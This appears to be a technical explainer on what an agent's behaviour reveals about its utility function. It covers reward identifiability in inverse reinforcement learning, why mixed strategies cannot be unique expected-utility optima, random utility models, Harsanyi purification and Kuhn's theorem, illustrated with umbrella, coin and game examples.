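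The 1999 paper also proves a converse. Apart from multiplying rewards by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimum when nothing is known about the environment. When the environment is known, many more changes preserve it, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes exactly which ones. For an optimal policy that uses all the best actions, one may choose any value for each state. The immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state must then equal that value for the best actions and fall short of it, by any amount, for every other action. In the umbrella problem, a and d can be any numbers, b must be less than a, and c must be less than d, which are the same two inequalities as before.

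Their results also show that little of this ambiguity comes from shaping. If every history starts in the same state, shaping adds the same number to the utility of each whole history, so it only moves the zero point. If we treat the weather as the starting state, shaping can raise both rainy utilities by the same amount, or both sunny ones, but it never changes the gaps a − b and d − c. An observer who sees only an optimal plan learns the signs of those gaps but not their sizes, which determine the switching points in the table.

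### What more data would add

An observer can measure the gaps by watching the agent decide before it sees the weather, under many forecasts. If it switches from leaving the umbrella to taking it when the chance of rain passes 1/3, then a − b must be twice d − c. Changing the forecast in the original problem would not help, because "take it only in rain" is best there whatever the forecast.

A theorem in *Expected utility as an expression of linear preference intensity* (Perea, 2025) covers the general case. It assumes that the observer knows how the agent ranks its choices under every possible belief about the state of the world, and that these rankings have an expected-utility representation. If no choice is weakly dominated, the rankings fix the utility differences between choices in each state, up to one common scale. A choice is weakly dominated if another is at least as good under every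 belief and better under some. The condition is necessary in the umbrella case. Someone who hates umbrellas in all weathers leaves theirs at home under every forecast, so the observer never sees them switch and can't compare the utility differences in wet and dry weather.

Even with the condition, the rankings don't determine whether the agent prefers rain to sunshine, because adding 50 to both rainy utilities doesn't change any difference between taking and leaving. To learn more, the observer would need preferences between lotteries over whole histories, including lotteries that no strategy can bring about. Skalse and colleagues show that such preferences determine the utilities of possible histories up to scale and zero point, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result in another setting.

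An agent's mistakes can also help an observer infer its utility function. Suppose the agent chooses noisily, so that the odds of an action rise exponentially with its advantage. An agent that takes the umbrella with probability 0.9 in rain and 0.2 in sunshine has odds of 9 to 1 and 4 to 1 in favour of the better action. The utility gaps a − b and d − c are then proportional to log 9 and log 4, so the first is about 1.6 times the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a policy with this kind of noise, when the noise's strength is known, determines the reward function up to potential shaping and changes that preserve each action's expected immediate reward. But the inference depends heavily on the assumed form of the noise.

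Recent identifiability results mostly concern agents that value randomness in their own choices as well as reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), showed that this assumption removes much of the ambiguity. The remaining ambiguity is potential shaping, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that no amount of data from a single environment removes it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite sets of states and actions.

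Another approach uses several agents that share a reward function but pursue it imperfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the observer knows an upper limit on how much each agent loses compared with the best policy. Each limit rules out some reward functions, so adding agents can only shrink the set that remains. Suppose the observer of the umbrella plan also learns that someone with the same utilities who always takes the umbrella loses at most 0.05. That person's loss is ½(d − c), so d − c is at most 0.1, an upper limit that the observer couldn't get from the optimal plan alone.

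Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1. They prove that, with enough coverage, an observer who sees only imperfect agents can find rewards under which the true best policy is optimal. The guarantee applies to a set of rewards that can still include the constant reward, so they need additional criteria to avoid choosing it.

Skalse and colleagues show that knowing the exact value of every action isn't enough to predict behaviour in other environments if rewards can depend on what happens next. Suppose the agent decides whether to take an umbrella before seeing the weather, rain has probability 1/2, and the observer knows that taking the umbrella is worth 6.5. This fits any a (its worth in rain) and c (its worth in dry weather) with a + c = 13. If the chance of rain falls to 0.4, taking it is worth 0.4a + 0.6c = 5.2 + 0.2c, which could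 be any number, depending on c.

### An agent that may be irrational

So far the observer has known that the agent maximises expected utility, apart from some noise or a bounded loss. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns reward functions into policies and contains all the agent's biases. The observer knows the policy and has to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

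Any reward function then fits any policy, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. The agent with the umbrella might want to get wet but be bad at achieving it. Observing the agent in more environments need not help. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with the ambiguity for rational agents, which can be mostly removed. Amin and Singh (2016) showed that observing optimal policies across all possible transition probabilities determines a rational agent's reward function, except for its scale and zero point.

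It is tempting to reply that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. They give three explanations that are almost as short as any can be:

- The planner always produces the observed policy, and the reward is 0 everywhere.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for following the observed policy and 0 otherwise.
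- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for following the observed policy and 0 otherwise.

The reward in the second explanation is a step-by-step version of the indicator function. All three explanations are short because a few simple instructions can build them from the policy, and every explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the policy. Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. If a planner and a reward explain the behaviour, so do the negated reward and a planner that negates it again before using it, and the two negations add very little code.

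These arguments assume a reasonable programming language, since one can always design a language in which a favoured explanation is short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation of human behaviour is much more complex than the degenerate ones, and support this with informal arguments about how intricate and variable human judgements of rationality are. But the negation argument doesn't need that conjecture to show that an observer can't use simplicity to determine whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want or what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about each other's motives.

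### How many bits a plan carries

The four cones are equal, so under the symmetric random draw the four plans are equally likely beforehand. An observer who learns which plan a rational agent follows therefore gains log₂ 4 = 2 bits about its utility function, namely the signs of a − b and d − c.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) applies the same kind of count to an observer who knows the agent's goal and wants to learn about its environment. The environment has n states and m actions, and the observer starts with a uniform distribution over all possible transition probabilities. The paper proves that an optimal policy conveys exactly n log m bits about the environment.

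The proof divides the space of environments into regions according to which policy is optimal. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current state picks one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ policies. Given any two policies, swapping the transition probabilities of their chosen actions in each state where they differ turns an environment where the first is optimal into one where the second is. The swap preserves volume, so all the regions are the same size. Environments with more than one optimal policy have zero total volume, so overlaps between regions can be ignored. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the environment down to one of mⁿ equal regions, which gives log mⁿ = n log m bits.

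The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the state and is not constant, and that the policy is exactly optimal, deterministic and memoryless. It covers discounted, average and finite-horizon rewards, with a minor condition in the finite-horizon case. The uniform prior can be replaced by any prior that stays the same when the actions are relabelled. With ten states and four actions, the policy conveys 20 bits about the environment, while a full description of the environment takes 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 real numbers. Optimal behaviour therefore requires some information about the environment, but for a single goal this can be a very small part of the full description.

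### Utility functions as names

The many-to-one map causes no trouble for someone who only needs to go from utility functions to plans. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, use it in this direction to study agents that can rewrite themselves. In one of their models, each action includes the name of the policy the agent will follow from the next step on, and a fixed dictionary assigns policies to names. The names have to be separate from the policies because, if an action could specify any policy, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. Some policies therefore have no name.

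In their other model, the agent instead chooses its next utility function and then acts optimally for it. Everitt and colleagues observe that the two models are nearly the same if each utility function is used as the name of a policy that is optimal for it. Every policy over ordinary actions can be named this way, using the discounted sum of scores for complying with the policy as the utility function. The models still differ because changing the utility function can also change how the agent evaluates its future actions.

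This identifies policies with utility functions by stipulation. All three functions in the umbrella table correspond to the policy "take it only in rain". A constant function also corresponds to a policy, but only because the model breaks ties arbitrarily, so the policy is whichever one the tie-break selects. A reader can use this mapping to find the policy for a given utility function, but an observer can't use it to determine which of a policy's many utility functions the agent was using.

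## A 70/30 random choice: why expected utility cannot single it out

An agent picks heads with probability 0.7 and tails with probability 0.3. The problem has two histories, "heads" and "tails", and nothing else in it is random. The agent follows its strategy whichever side it picks, so the indicator function gives 1 to both histories and makes every strategy optimal. No other utility function over histories makes the 70/30 strategy the only optimal one either.

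### The linearity argument

Suppose the agent picks heads with probability p. Its expected utility is

p × u(heads) + (1 − p) × u(tails) = u(tails) + p × [u(heads) − u(tails)]

Expected utility is a straight line when plotted against p. If the line rises, the best choice is p = 1, and if it falls, p = 0. A probability of 0.7 is optimal only if the line is flat, and then every other probability is optimal too. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, likewise concludes that in games with two actions per player, a strategy that gives both actions positive probability is never the unique best response.

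Repeating the choice does not let expected utility single out the 70/30 strategy. If an agent picks ten times, a utility function can reward the right frequency by assigning 1 to every history with exactly seven heads and 0 to the rest. An agent that picks heads with probability 0.7 each time gets exactly seven heads only about 27% of the time. The fixed plan "heads seven times, then tails three times" always gets exactly seven, so it has a higher expected utility than the random strategy.

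The general proof is just as short. Let σ be a mixed strategy in a finite decision problem, and let σ(π) be the weight it gives to the pure strategy π. The probability of each history under σ is the weighted average of its probabilities under the pure strategies, so

EU(σ, u) = Σ σ(π) × EU(π, u), summed over all pure strategies π

The expected utility of a mixed strategy σ is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the pure strategies in its support. An average equals its largest entry only if every entry with positive weight does. So if σ is optimal, every pure strategy in its support is optimal, and so is every other mixture of them. This means σ can be the unique optimum only if all these strategies are outcome-equivalent to it. A mixed strategy is therefore the unique optimum of some utility function exactly when it is outcome-equivalent to a pure strategy.

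With perfect recall, the result also holds for behaviour strategies because, by Kuhn's theorem, each has an outcome-equivalent mixed strategy. For example, the agent that carries its umbrella with probability 0.9 in rain and 0.2 in sunshine behaves optimally only if taking and leaving the umbrella have equal utility in rain, and also in sunshine. All strategies are then equally good. Randomising at points the agent never reaches does not affect the outcome. The argument can fail for agents without perfect recall, such as the absent-minded driver.

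The proof also assumes that the probabilities of chance's moves don't depend on the strategy. *On the normative status of mixed strategies* (Zollman 2020) discusses a case, introduced by Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978, that breaks this assumption. An agent must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and an oracle predicts which and sends Death there. If the oracle can foresee that the agent will toss a coin but not how it will land, tossing it raises the chance of survival from 0 to 1/2. Randomising is better than either pure strategy here because the agent's strategy affects where the oracle sends Death.

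### What a utility function can mark

If the agent has a third option, refusing to pick, and heads and tails each have utility 1 while refusing has utility 0, then the 70/30 strategy has an expected utility of 1. So do a 50/50 choice and always picking heads. Any strategy that sometimes refuses has a lower expected utility. The utility function therefore determines which actions the agent might take, but not how often it takes each one.

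The same construction works for every behaviour strategy. The utility function assigns 1 to each history that the strategy could produce and 0 to the rest. Another strategy then has expected utility 1 only if it never takes an action that the original strategy rules out. The 2022 proof that any policy is optimal under some reward function also penalises actions that the policy rules out. It can cover random policies because it only shows that they are optimal, not that they are uniquely optimal.

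For a mixed strategy, there may be no utility function that singles out even the set of plans the agent draws from. Suppose the agent draws "take the umbrella only in rain" with probability 0.7 and "take it only in sunshine" with probability 0.3. Both plans are optimal only if taking and leaving the umbrella are equally good in each kind of weather. Then "always take it" and "never take it" are also optimal, although the agent never draws them.

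The utility functions that make a genuinely random strategy optimal all lie on the boundaries between the cones of the pure strategies. An observer learns very little from seeing such a strategy. If the observer assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, they will conclude from either a 70/30 or a 50/50 choice that heads and tails have equal utility.

### Drawing the utility function at random

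A weaker kind of representation can single out the 70/30 choice. Before each choice, the agent draws one of two utility functions and maximises it. With probability 0.7 it draws the function that gives 1 to heads and 0 to tails, and with probability 0.3 the function that gives 0 to heads and 1 to tails. Each function has a unique optimum, so the agent picks heads 70% of the time.

The agent has to draw one of the two utility functions before it maximises. If it instead maximises their average, using the same weights, heads has a utility of 0.7 and tails 0.3, so it picks heads every time.

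We can extend the recipe to every mixed strategy by drawing the indicator function of each pure strategy with the probability that the mixed strategy gives to it. This is a much weaker result than representation by a single utility function, because it only moves the probabilities from the strategy to a distribution over utility functions, which we chose to match them.

Economists call this a random utility model, which Block and Marschak pioneered around 1960. The distribution can describe one person whose tastes vary or a population whose members differ (Lin 2026, *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*). In the population case, 70% of people prefer heads and nobody randomises.

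*Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) sets out the standard version, which has a finite set of alternatives. An agent who faces a menu draws a ranking of the alternatives, without ties, and takes the highest-ranked one on the menu. The data are how often the agent chooses each alternative from every possible menu.

### Choices that no random utility model fits

The model can fit any choice frequencies when there are two alternatives, but not always when there are three. Suppose people choose coffee over tea half the time, but choose coffee 60% of the time when juice is also on the menu. Any ranking that puts coffee above both tea and juice also puts it above tea, so under the model, adding juice can't raise coffee's share.

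Having four alternatives adds a further restriction. Suppose coffee's share is 50% when the only other option is tea, 40% when juice or cocoa alone is added, and 20% when both are added. Coffee's share never rises as the menu grows, but the data still don't fit. Adding juice alone lowers the share by 10 points, as does adding cocoa alone, so adding both can lower it by at most 20 points, to 30%.

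Block and Marschak's polynomials turn this reasoning into a test. The relevant one here is 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.1. If the data came from a random utility model, this number would be the probability of ranking coffee above tea but below both juice and cocoa, and a probability can't be negative. Each alternative on each menu has one such alternating sum. As Turansick explains, Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1978 that choice frequencies fit some distribution over rankings exactly when none of these sums is negative.

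### Many distributions for the same frequencies

When a distribution exists, it may not be the only one. In the coin problem, the functions that favour heads must have a total probability of 0.7, but we can divide this among them in any way. The observer has the same problem, because the choice shows which cone a function belongs to but not where it lies in the cone.

In the umbrella problem, even the probabilities of the cones are uncertain. The table gives three distributions over plans, and under each the agent takes the umbrella 90% of the time in rain and 20% of the time in sunshine.

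| Plan | Independent draws | Fewest "only in rain" | Most "only in rain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| take it only in rain | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| always take it | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| never take it | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0 |
| take it only in sunshine | 0.02 | 0 | 0.10 |

The frequencies determine how often the agent prefers to take the umbrella in rain and how often it prefers to take it in sunshine, but not how often it has both preferences at once, because no history contains both kinds of weather.

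Peter Fishburn published an example with the same structure in 1998. *Identification in Stochastic Choice* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2026) gives a version in which voters consider four transport policies, and all of them rank rail and buses above congestion charges and bike lanes. A quarter rank rail above buses, and charges above lanes. Another quarter reverse both pairs, three eighths reverse only charges and lanes, and one eighth reverse only rail and buses. From votes on every possible menu, an analyst could conclude only that the share of voters who rank rail above buses and lanes above charges is between 1/4 and 5/8.

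This is because one can move equal weight from each of the first two groups to the other two, or the reverse, without changing any vote share. Caradonna and Turansick prove that two distributions over rankings give the same choice frequencies on every menu if and only if a finite series of such exchanges turns one into the other. An exchange requires two rankings that have the same alternatives in the top places but order both the top group and the rest differently. That takes at least four alternatives, so with three or fewer, the choice frequencies determine the distribution over rankings.

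With four or more options, the data may not even show which rankings exist in the population. In Fishburn's example, an equal split between the first two groups gives the same choice frequencies as an equal split between the other two, though the two populations share no ranking.

### Choices between lotteries

More informative menus make the distribution over utility functions unique. In Gul and Pesendorfer's *Random expected utility* (2006), the agent chooses among lotteries by drawing a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function at random and maximising its expected value. Choice frequencies then determine the distribution over these functions, apart from their scale and zero point.

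Lin gives a short proof for money prizes, assuming that people always prefer more money. With three prizes, the smallest has utility 0 and the largest has utility 1, as before, so only the utility of the middle prize, v, varies from draw to draw. The agent chooses between the middle prize for certain and a gamble that yields the largest prize with probability t and otherwise the smallest. It takes the gamble when v < t. If it does so 30% of the time at t = 0.6, then v is below 0.6 with probability 0.3. Observing how often it takes the gamble at each t therefore gives the whole distribution of v.

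With more prizes, several utilities vary at once and may be correlated. Choices between suitable lotteries reveal the distribution of every weighted sum of these utilities. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a standard result in probability, those distributions determine the utilities' joint distribution, including the correlations, which choices from menus of plain alternatives do not determine.

The uniqueness depends on the theory of risk. Lin shows that it still holds in a model with one extra parameter, in which people also weigh disappointment. In another model close to expected utility, which gives the prizes different weights, it holds with three prizes but fails with four or more.

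One of Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions for choice frequencies to fit their model is also that the agent never chooses a lottery that is a mixture of others on the menu. This is the linearity argument in another form. If an agent's tastes favour heads 70% of the time and the menu is heads, tails and a 70/30 gamble between them, it will pick heads 70% of the time, tails 30% of the time, and never the gamble.

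### Harsanyi's purification

In the coin problem, we chose the distribution over utility functions to produce 70/30. In games with more than one player, the game itself can determine the weights. In 1973, John Harsanyi used random utilities to explain why players would appear to randomise in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

In the lecture slides *ECO2030*, Osborne (2018) works through a game in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different ones. The version below replaces the concerts with heads and tails and changes the payoffs so that the mixed equilibrium is 70/30. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

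| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: heads | 7 + sx, 3 + sy | sx, 0 |
| Player 1: tails | 0, sy | 3, 7 |

The numbers x and y are the players' moods. They are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Each player knows only their own mood. The positive number s measures how much moods matter.

We first leave moods out by setting s = 0. Always matching on heads is an equilibrium, and so is always matching on tails. In a third, mixed equilibrium, player 1 picks heads with probability 0.7 and player 2 picks heads with probability 0.3. Player 1 then expects 7 × 0.3 = 2.1 from heads and 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 from tails, and so is indifferent between them. Player 2 is indifferent for the same reason.

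Now let s be positive, and look for an equilibrium in which player 1 picks heads when x > −k and player 2 picks heads when y > k, for some k between 0 and 1. Player 2 picks heads with probability q = (1 − k)/2, so player 1 expects 7q + sx from heads and 3(1 − q) from tails. Heads is better when sx > 3 − 10q = 5k − 2. For the switching point to be x = −k, we need −sk = 5k − 2, which gives

k = 2/(5 + s)

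Player 2's condition gives the same k. Player 1 picks heads with probability (1 + k)/2. This is 2/3 when s = 1 and about 0.696 when s = 0.1, and it approaches 0.7 as s approaches 0.

Nobody in this equilibrium chooses at random. With s = 0.1, a player 1 with mood 0.5 gains about 0.09 by picking heads, and one with mood −0.5 gains about 0.01 by picking tails. A player is indifferent only if their mood is exactly at the switching point, which has probability zero. Someone who can't see the moods still observes heads about 70% of the time.

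Harsanyi proved that this works for almost every mixed equilibrium of almost every finite game. With small, independent, private shocks to the payoffs, the game has equilibria in which every player has a strictly best action, and the frequencies of these actions approach those of the mixed equilibrium as the shocks shrink to zero. His theorem leaves open whether this also works for games played in several stages. Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024), in *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, extend the approach to such games by adding a shock to each player's payoff at every possible end of the game.

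In the example, the distribution of moods hardly matters when s is small. If player 1 picked heads much more or less than 70% of the time, player 2 would no longer be nearly indifferent, and a small mood could not make player 2's choice vary. A problem with one agent has no second player to keep the probability near 70%. If heads and tails have equal utility and we add a small shock to the utility of heads, the agent picks heads exactly as often as the shock is positive. A symmetric shock therefore gives 50/50, however small it is, and we get 70/30 only if we choose a distribution in which the shock is positive 70% of the time.

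A player can also use private information instead of a coin to choose between actions, without making any action strictly better. Zollman describes a simplified version of a poker game that Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analysed in 1949. Each player antes $1. One player's card is face up and shows 5/12, and the other's is hidden and equally likely to show any number from 0 to 1. The player with the hidden card may bet $2, and the opponent may match the bet or fold. In equilibrium, the player with the hidden card always bets with a winning card and bluffs with a losing one 70% of the time. Instead of randomising, this player can bluff with cards below 7/24 and check with cards between 7/24 and 5/12. But bluffing and checking are still equally good with each losing card, so the player has no reason to prefer this rule to one that bluffs less often.

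### Why use the equilibrium weights?

Indifference raises a problem for equilibrium theory. Suppose Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Bob pays Ann 3 if both show heads and 7 if both show tails, and otherwise nobody pays. In the only equilibrium, each shows heads with probability 0.7. Ann then expects 2.1 whether she shows heads or tails. She could show heads every time and do just as well, so expected utility gives her no reason to choose a probability of 0.7.

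The philosophers Allan Gibbard and Edward McClennen both found this strange. Gibbard's *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992) comments on McClennen's *The theory of rationality for ideal games* (1992). Gibbard calls a strategy self-ratifying if someone who knew they were adopting it would still think it offered the best prospects. If Ann plans to show heads 80% of the time and Bob works this out, he expects to lose 2.4 with heads and 1.4 with tails, so he shows tails, and Ann would do better to show tails too. Only the 0.7 strategy ratifies itself, but only weakly, because it makes every other strategy look equally good.

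The argument depends on Bob working out what Ann will do. In an earlier version of McClennen's paper, *Rational choice in the context of ideal games*, this follows from common knowledge, under which any conclusive reason one player has for a choice is also available to the others. According to Gibbard, McClennen accepts the standard solution for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but thinks expected-utility reasoning cannot support it. McClennen concludes that dealing with rational opponents takes a different kind of rationality from dealing with nature.

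Gibbard disagrees, and describes a case without an opponent. Smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, which also makes them reckless about smoking. The higher the probability with which people choose to smoke, the more likely they are to have the gene. Suppose smoking has a benefit of 1 and does harm of 10 to those with the gene, and someone who smokes with probability r has the gene with probability r/7. People at r = 0 can conclude that smoking is safe for them, and people at r = 1 can conclude that its expected harm exceeds its benefit. At r = 0.7 the gene has probability 0.1, so smoking and abstaining are equally good, and this strategy again ratifies itself only weakly. Gibbard concludes that the trouble comes from choices that are evidence about things they can't affect, whether or not another person is involved.

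For games, Gibbard suggests giving up the assumption that a person's situation and rationality determine a single strategy. Ann may then be free to show heads, show tails, or randomise however she likes. The equilibrium only requires Bob to believe that she will show heads with probability 0.7, perhaps because he can't tell which of two types of person she is. Gibbard admits that he can't fully work this out, and doubts that it helps with the smoking case. Zollman reports that many game theorists have since come to a similar view, that a mixed strategy describes the other players' uncertainty. Osborne's textbook gives another reading, in which each member of a large population always makes the same choice and 70% of them choose heads. On both readings, Ann doesn't have to randomise 70/30, but 70/30 is then no longer her own strategy.

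Another reply does give Ann a reason to use 0.7. If Bob would detect any probability p that she chose and respond to it, she would earn the smaller of 3p and 7(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.7. Her expected utility is no longer linear in p because Bob's move now depends on p, as the oracle's does in the Damascus case. But Gibbard warns against slipping into the assumption that Bob would detect whatever she chose. Ann may reasonably think that if she is going to choose 0.8, Bob expects it, but it doesn't follow that if she were to choose 0.8, he would have expected it. In a game of chicken, two drivers who each reasoned in the second way would both drive straight, each confident that the other would foresee it and swerve.

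Repeated play is a more ordinary way for an opponent to track one's choices. Zollman mentions the poker professional Annie Duke, who found that Erik Seidel adapted to her play faster than she could adapt to his. She switched to a strategy that limited how much he could gain by adapting, and beat him. But she was protected because he couldn't predict her, and a fixed rule too complicated for him to learn would have protected her just as well.

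## Strategies with the same expected utility under every utility function

A 70/30 choice between heads and tails and a 50/50 choice are both optimal only under utility functions that give heads and tails equal utility. But if heads is worth 1 and tails 0, the 70/30 choice has an expected utility of 0.7 and the 50/50 choice has 0.5. A strategy's expected-utility profile, meaning its expected utility under every utility function, therefore carries more information than the set of utility functions that make it optimal. The claim of separation, that strategies differ exactly when their profiles do, is true if "different" refers to outcome distributions and false if it refers to the rules themselves.

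### The profile theorem

Two strategies have the same expected utility under every utility function if and only if they are outcome-equivalent.

If two strategies give every history the same probability, they have the same expected utility under every utility function, because a strategy affects expected utility only through those probabilities.

For the "only if" part, for any history g, let u give 1 to g and 0 to every other history. Every term in the expected utility except the one for g is then zero, so EU(σ, u) = P(g | σ). Two strategies with the same profile must therefore give g the same probability. Since g was arbitrary, they give every history the same probability.

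The proof doesn't depend on the agent's memory, so it also covers agents without perfect recall. For infinite histories, we use utility functions that assign 1 to every history that begins with a given finite sequence of events.

Outcome equivalence doesn't depend on the exact probabilities of chance's moves either. The chance part of a history's probability is positive and the same for every strategy, so two strategies are outcome-equivalent exactly when their strategy parts agree for every history. Changing the forecast from 50% rain to 10% therefore can't make two equivalent strategies inequivalent.

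The outcome distributions also determine how much two profiles can differ. If utilities must lie between 0 and 1, the largest difference in expected utility is half the sum of the absolute differences between each history's probabilities under the two strategies. A utility function reaches this maximum if it assigns 1 to the histories that one strategy makes more likely and 0 to the rest. For the 70/30 and 50/50 choices, the maximum is 0.2.

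Grouping strategies by the utility functions that make them optimal gives far fewer classes than grouping them by profile. In the umbrella problem, let r and s be the probabilities of taking the umbrella in rain and in sunshine. Each pair (r, s) is a point in a square and has its own profile. But by the linearity argument, all the points inside the square are optimal under the same utility functions, and so are all the points inside any one edge. Grouping by optimality therefore gives only nine classes: the four corners, the four edges and the interior.

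### Three umbrella strategies with one profile

Consider three ways of randomising in the umbrella problem.

| Strategy | Takes it in rain | Takes it in sunshine | In the other weather, it would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw "always" or "never", 1/2 each | 1/2 | 1/2 | the same |
| Draw "only in rain" or "only in sunshine", 1/2 each | 1/2 | 1/2 | the opposite |
| See the weather, then toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | whatever the coin showed |

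Each strategy gives all four histories probability 1/4, so they have the same expected utility under every utility function over histories. With the utilities used earlier (in rain, 6 for taking the umbrella and 0 for leaving it; in sunshine, 7 for taking it and 10 for leaving it), the mix of "always" and "never" has expected utility ½ × 6.5 + ½ × 5 = 5.75. The mix of "only in rain" and "only in sunshine" has ½ × 8 + ½ × 3.5 = 5.75, and the coin has (6 + 0 + 7 + 10)/4 = 5.75.

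There are infinitely many others. For any t from 0 to ½, a strategy that gives "always" and "never" weight t each, and the other two plans weight ½ − t each, produces the same outcome distribution. These strategies differ only in how the agent's action in rain is related to what it would have done in sunshine, and that relation does not appear in any history.

Although the theorem uses all utility functions, two are enough here to distinguish every pair of strategies that expected utility can distinguish. The first assigns 1 to (rain, take) and 0 to the other histories, so a strategy's expected utility is r/2. The second assigns 1 to (shine, take) and 0 to the others, so the expected utility is s/2. These two values determine r and s, which determine the probabilities of all four histories.

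A single utility function can't distinguish all random strategies. With the utilities above, expected utility is 5 + 3r − 1.5s, so the four pure strategies have different values of 8, 6.5, 5 and 3.5. But an agent that takes the umbrella half the time in rain and never in sunshine also has an expected utility of 6.5, the same as "always take it". Any other single function also produces ties, because it reduces r and s to one number.

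### Kuhn's theorem

The coin toss in the table is a behaviour strategy, and the other two are mixed strategies. Kuhn's theorem gives the conditions under which we can replace one kind with the other without changing the outcome distribution. Such a replacement also doesn't change the expected utility under any utility function, by the profile theorem.

To turn a mixed strategy into a behaviour strategy, look at each decision point and keep only the plans that allow the agent to reach it. The probability of an action there is

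(weight of the plans that allow the point and choose the action) ÷ (weight of the plans that allow the point)

If no plan with positive weight allows the decision point to be reached, the behaviour strategy can use any probabilities there. To convert a behaviour strategy back into a mixed strategy, each plan is given a weight equal to the product of the probabilities that the behaviour strategy gives to the plan's actions at all the decision points.

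*Sequential Games* gives the example of a player who stays out or goes in, and after going in moves up or down. Suppose she draws "in, up" with probability 1/6 and "in, down" with probability 1/3, and divides the remaining 1/2 in any way between "out, up" and "out, down". Her behaviour strategy is then to go in with probability 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2, and after that to move up with probability (1/6) ÷ (1/2) = 1/3. Multiplying these probabilities back together always gives "out, up" a weight of 1/6 and "out, down" a weight of 1/3. The conversion therefore loses the original division, which has no effect on the outcome.

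The textbook also counts how many more numbers it takes to specify a mixed strategy than a behaviour strategy. If an agent sees one of ten kinds of weather and then takes or leaves an umbrella, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans, so a mixed strategy needs 1,023 numbers, while a behaviour strategy needs ten. Ten utility functions, each rewarding the agent for taking the umbrella in one kind of weather, are enough to distinguish any two strategies that are not outcome-equivalent.

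Perfect recall matters when a decision point contains several situations. If the agent has perfect recall, the same plans lead to every situation in the decision point, so a single set of probabilities works for all of them. If the agent forgets, different plans may lead to different situations within the same decision point.

Suppose an agent puts on boots or sandals, forgets which, and then decides whether to take an umbrella. Under one mixed strategy, it picks "boots, umbrella" or "sandals, no umbrella" with probability 1/2 each. Under a behaviour strategy, it chooses boots with probability p and the umbrella with probability q, whichever shoes it has on. It never ends up with boots and no umbrella, or with sandals and an umbrella, only if p(1 − q) = 0 and (1 − p)q = 0. Both equations hold only when p = q = 1 or p = q = 0, and then the agent makes the same choices every time. So no behaviour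 strategy has the same profile as the mixed strategy. An agent that remembered its shoes could match the mixed strategy by tossing a coin to choose them and taking the umbrella only with boots.

The mixed strategy can coordinate the two choices because the agent draws both at once. An agent that remembers which plan it drew could work out which shoes it is wearing, even though the problem is set up so that the agent forgets this. The doctoral dissertation *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* (1994) makes the general point that when recall fails, a strategy may contain information that the division into decision points leaves out.

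Kuhn also proved the converse, that an agent must have perfect recall if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, point out that well-known textbooks, and even Kuhn's own later lecture notes, prove only that perfect recall is sufficient. Converting behaviour strategies to mixed strategies requires less than perfect recall. Multiplying the probabilities works unless the agent can meet the same decision point twice in one history, as the absent-minded driver does.

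Foo and Schipper extend the theorem to players who can't conceive of some actions or events until play reveals them. Such a player can plan in advance only for what they can currently imagine. Perfect recall still guarantees an equivalent behaviour strategy, provided that players don't fill gaps in their understanding with false beliefs about what has happened. The converse fails in general, but it holds if each player's awareness stays constant along every path of play, which Foo and Schipper acknowledge is a strong condition.

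### Plans for situations that never arise

Pure strategies can also share a profile. *Sequential Games* proves that two pure strategies lead to the same history, whatever everyone else does, exactly when they allow the same decision points and prescribe the same action at each. The number of pure strategies equivalent to a given one, including itself, is the product of the numbers of actions at the decision points it rules out. In the earlier problem, the agent sees the weather only if it goes out, so 2 × 2 = 4 equivalent plans begin with "stay in".

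These differences don't affect what happens, but they can reflect what a player believes. In another of the textbook's examples, Ann can take a payoff of 2 or join Bob in a game where each of them picks one of two events. She gets 3 if both pick her favourite, 1 if both pick his, and 0 if they pick different ones. Let q be the probability she assigns to Bob picking her favourite. If she joined, she would expect 3q from picking her favourite and 1 − q from picking his, so she would pick hers if q is greater than 1/4. She joins only if q is greater than 2/3, because only then is 3q greater than 2.

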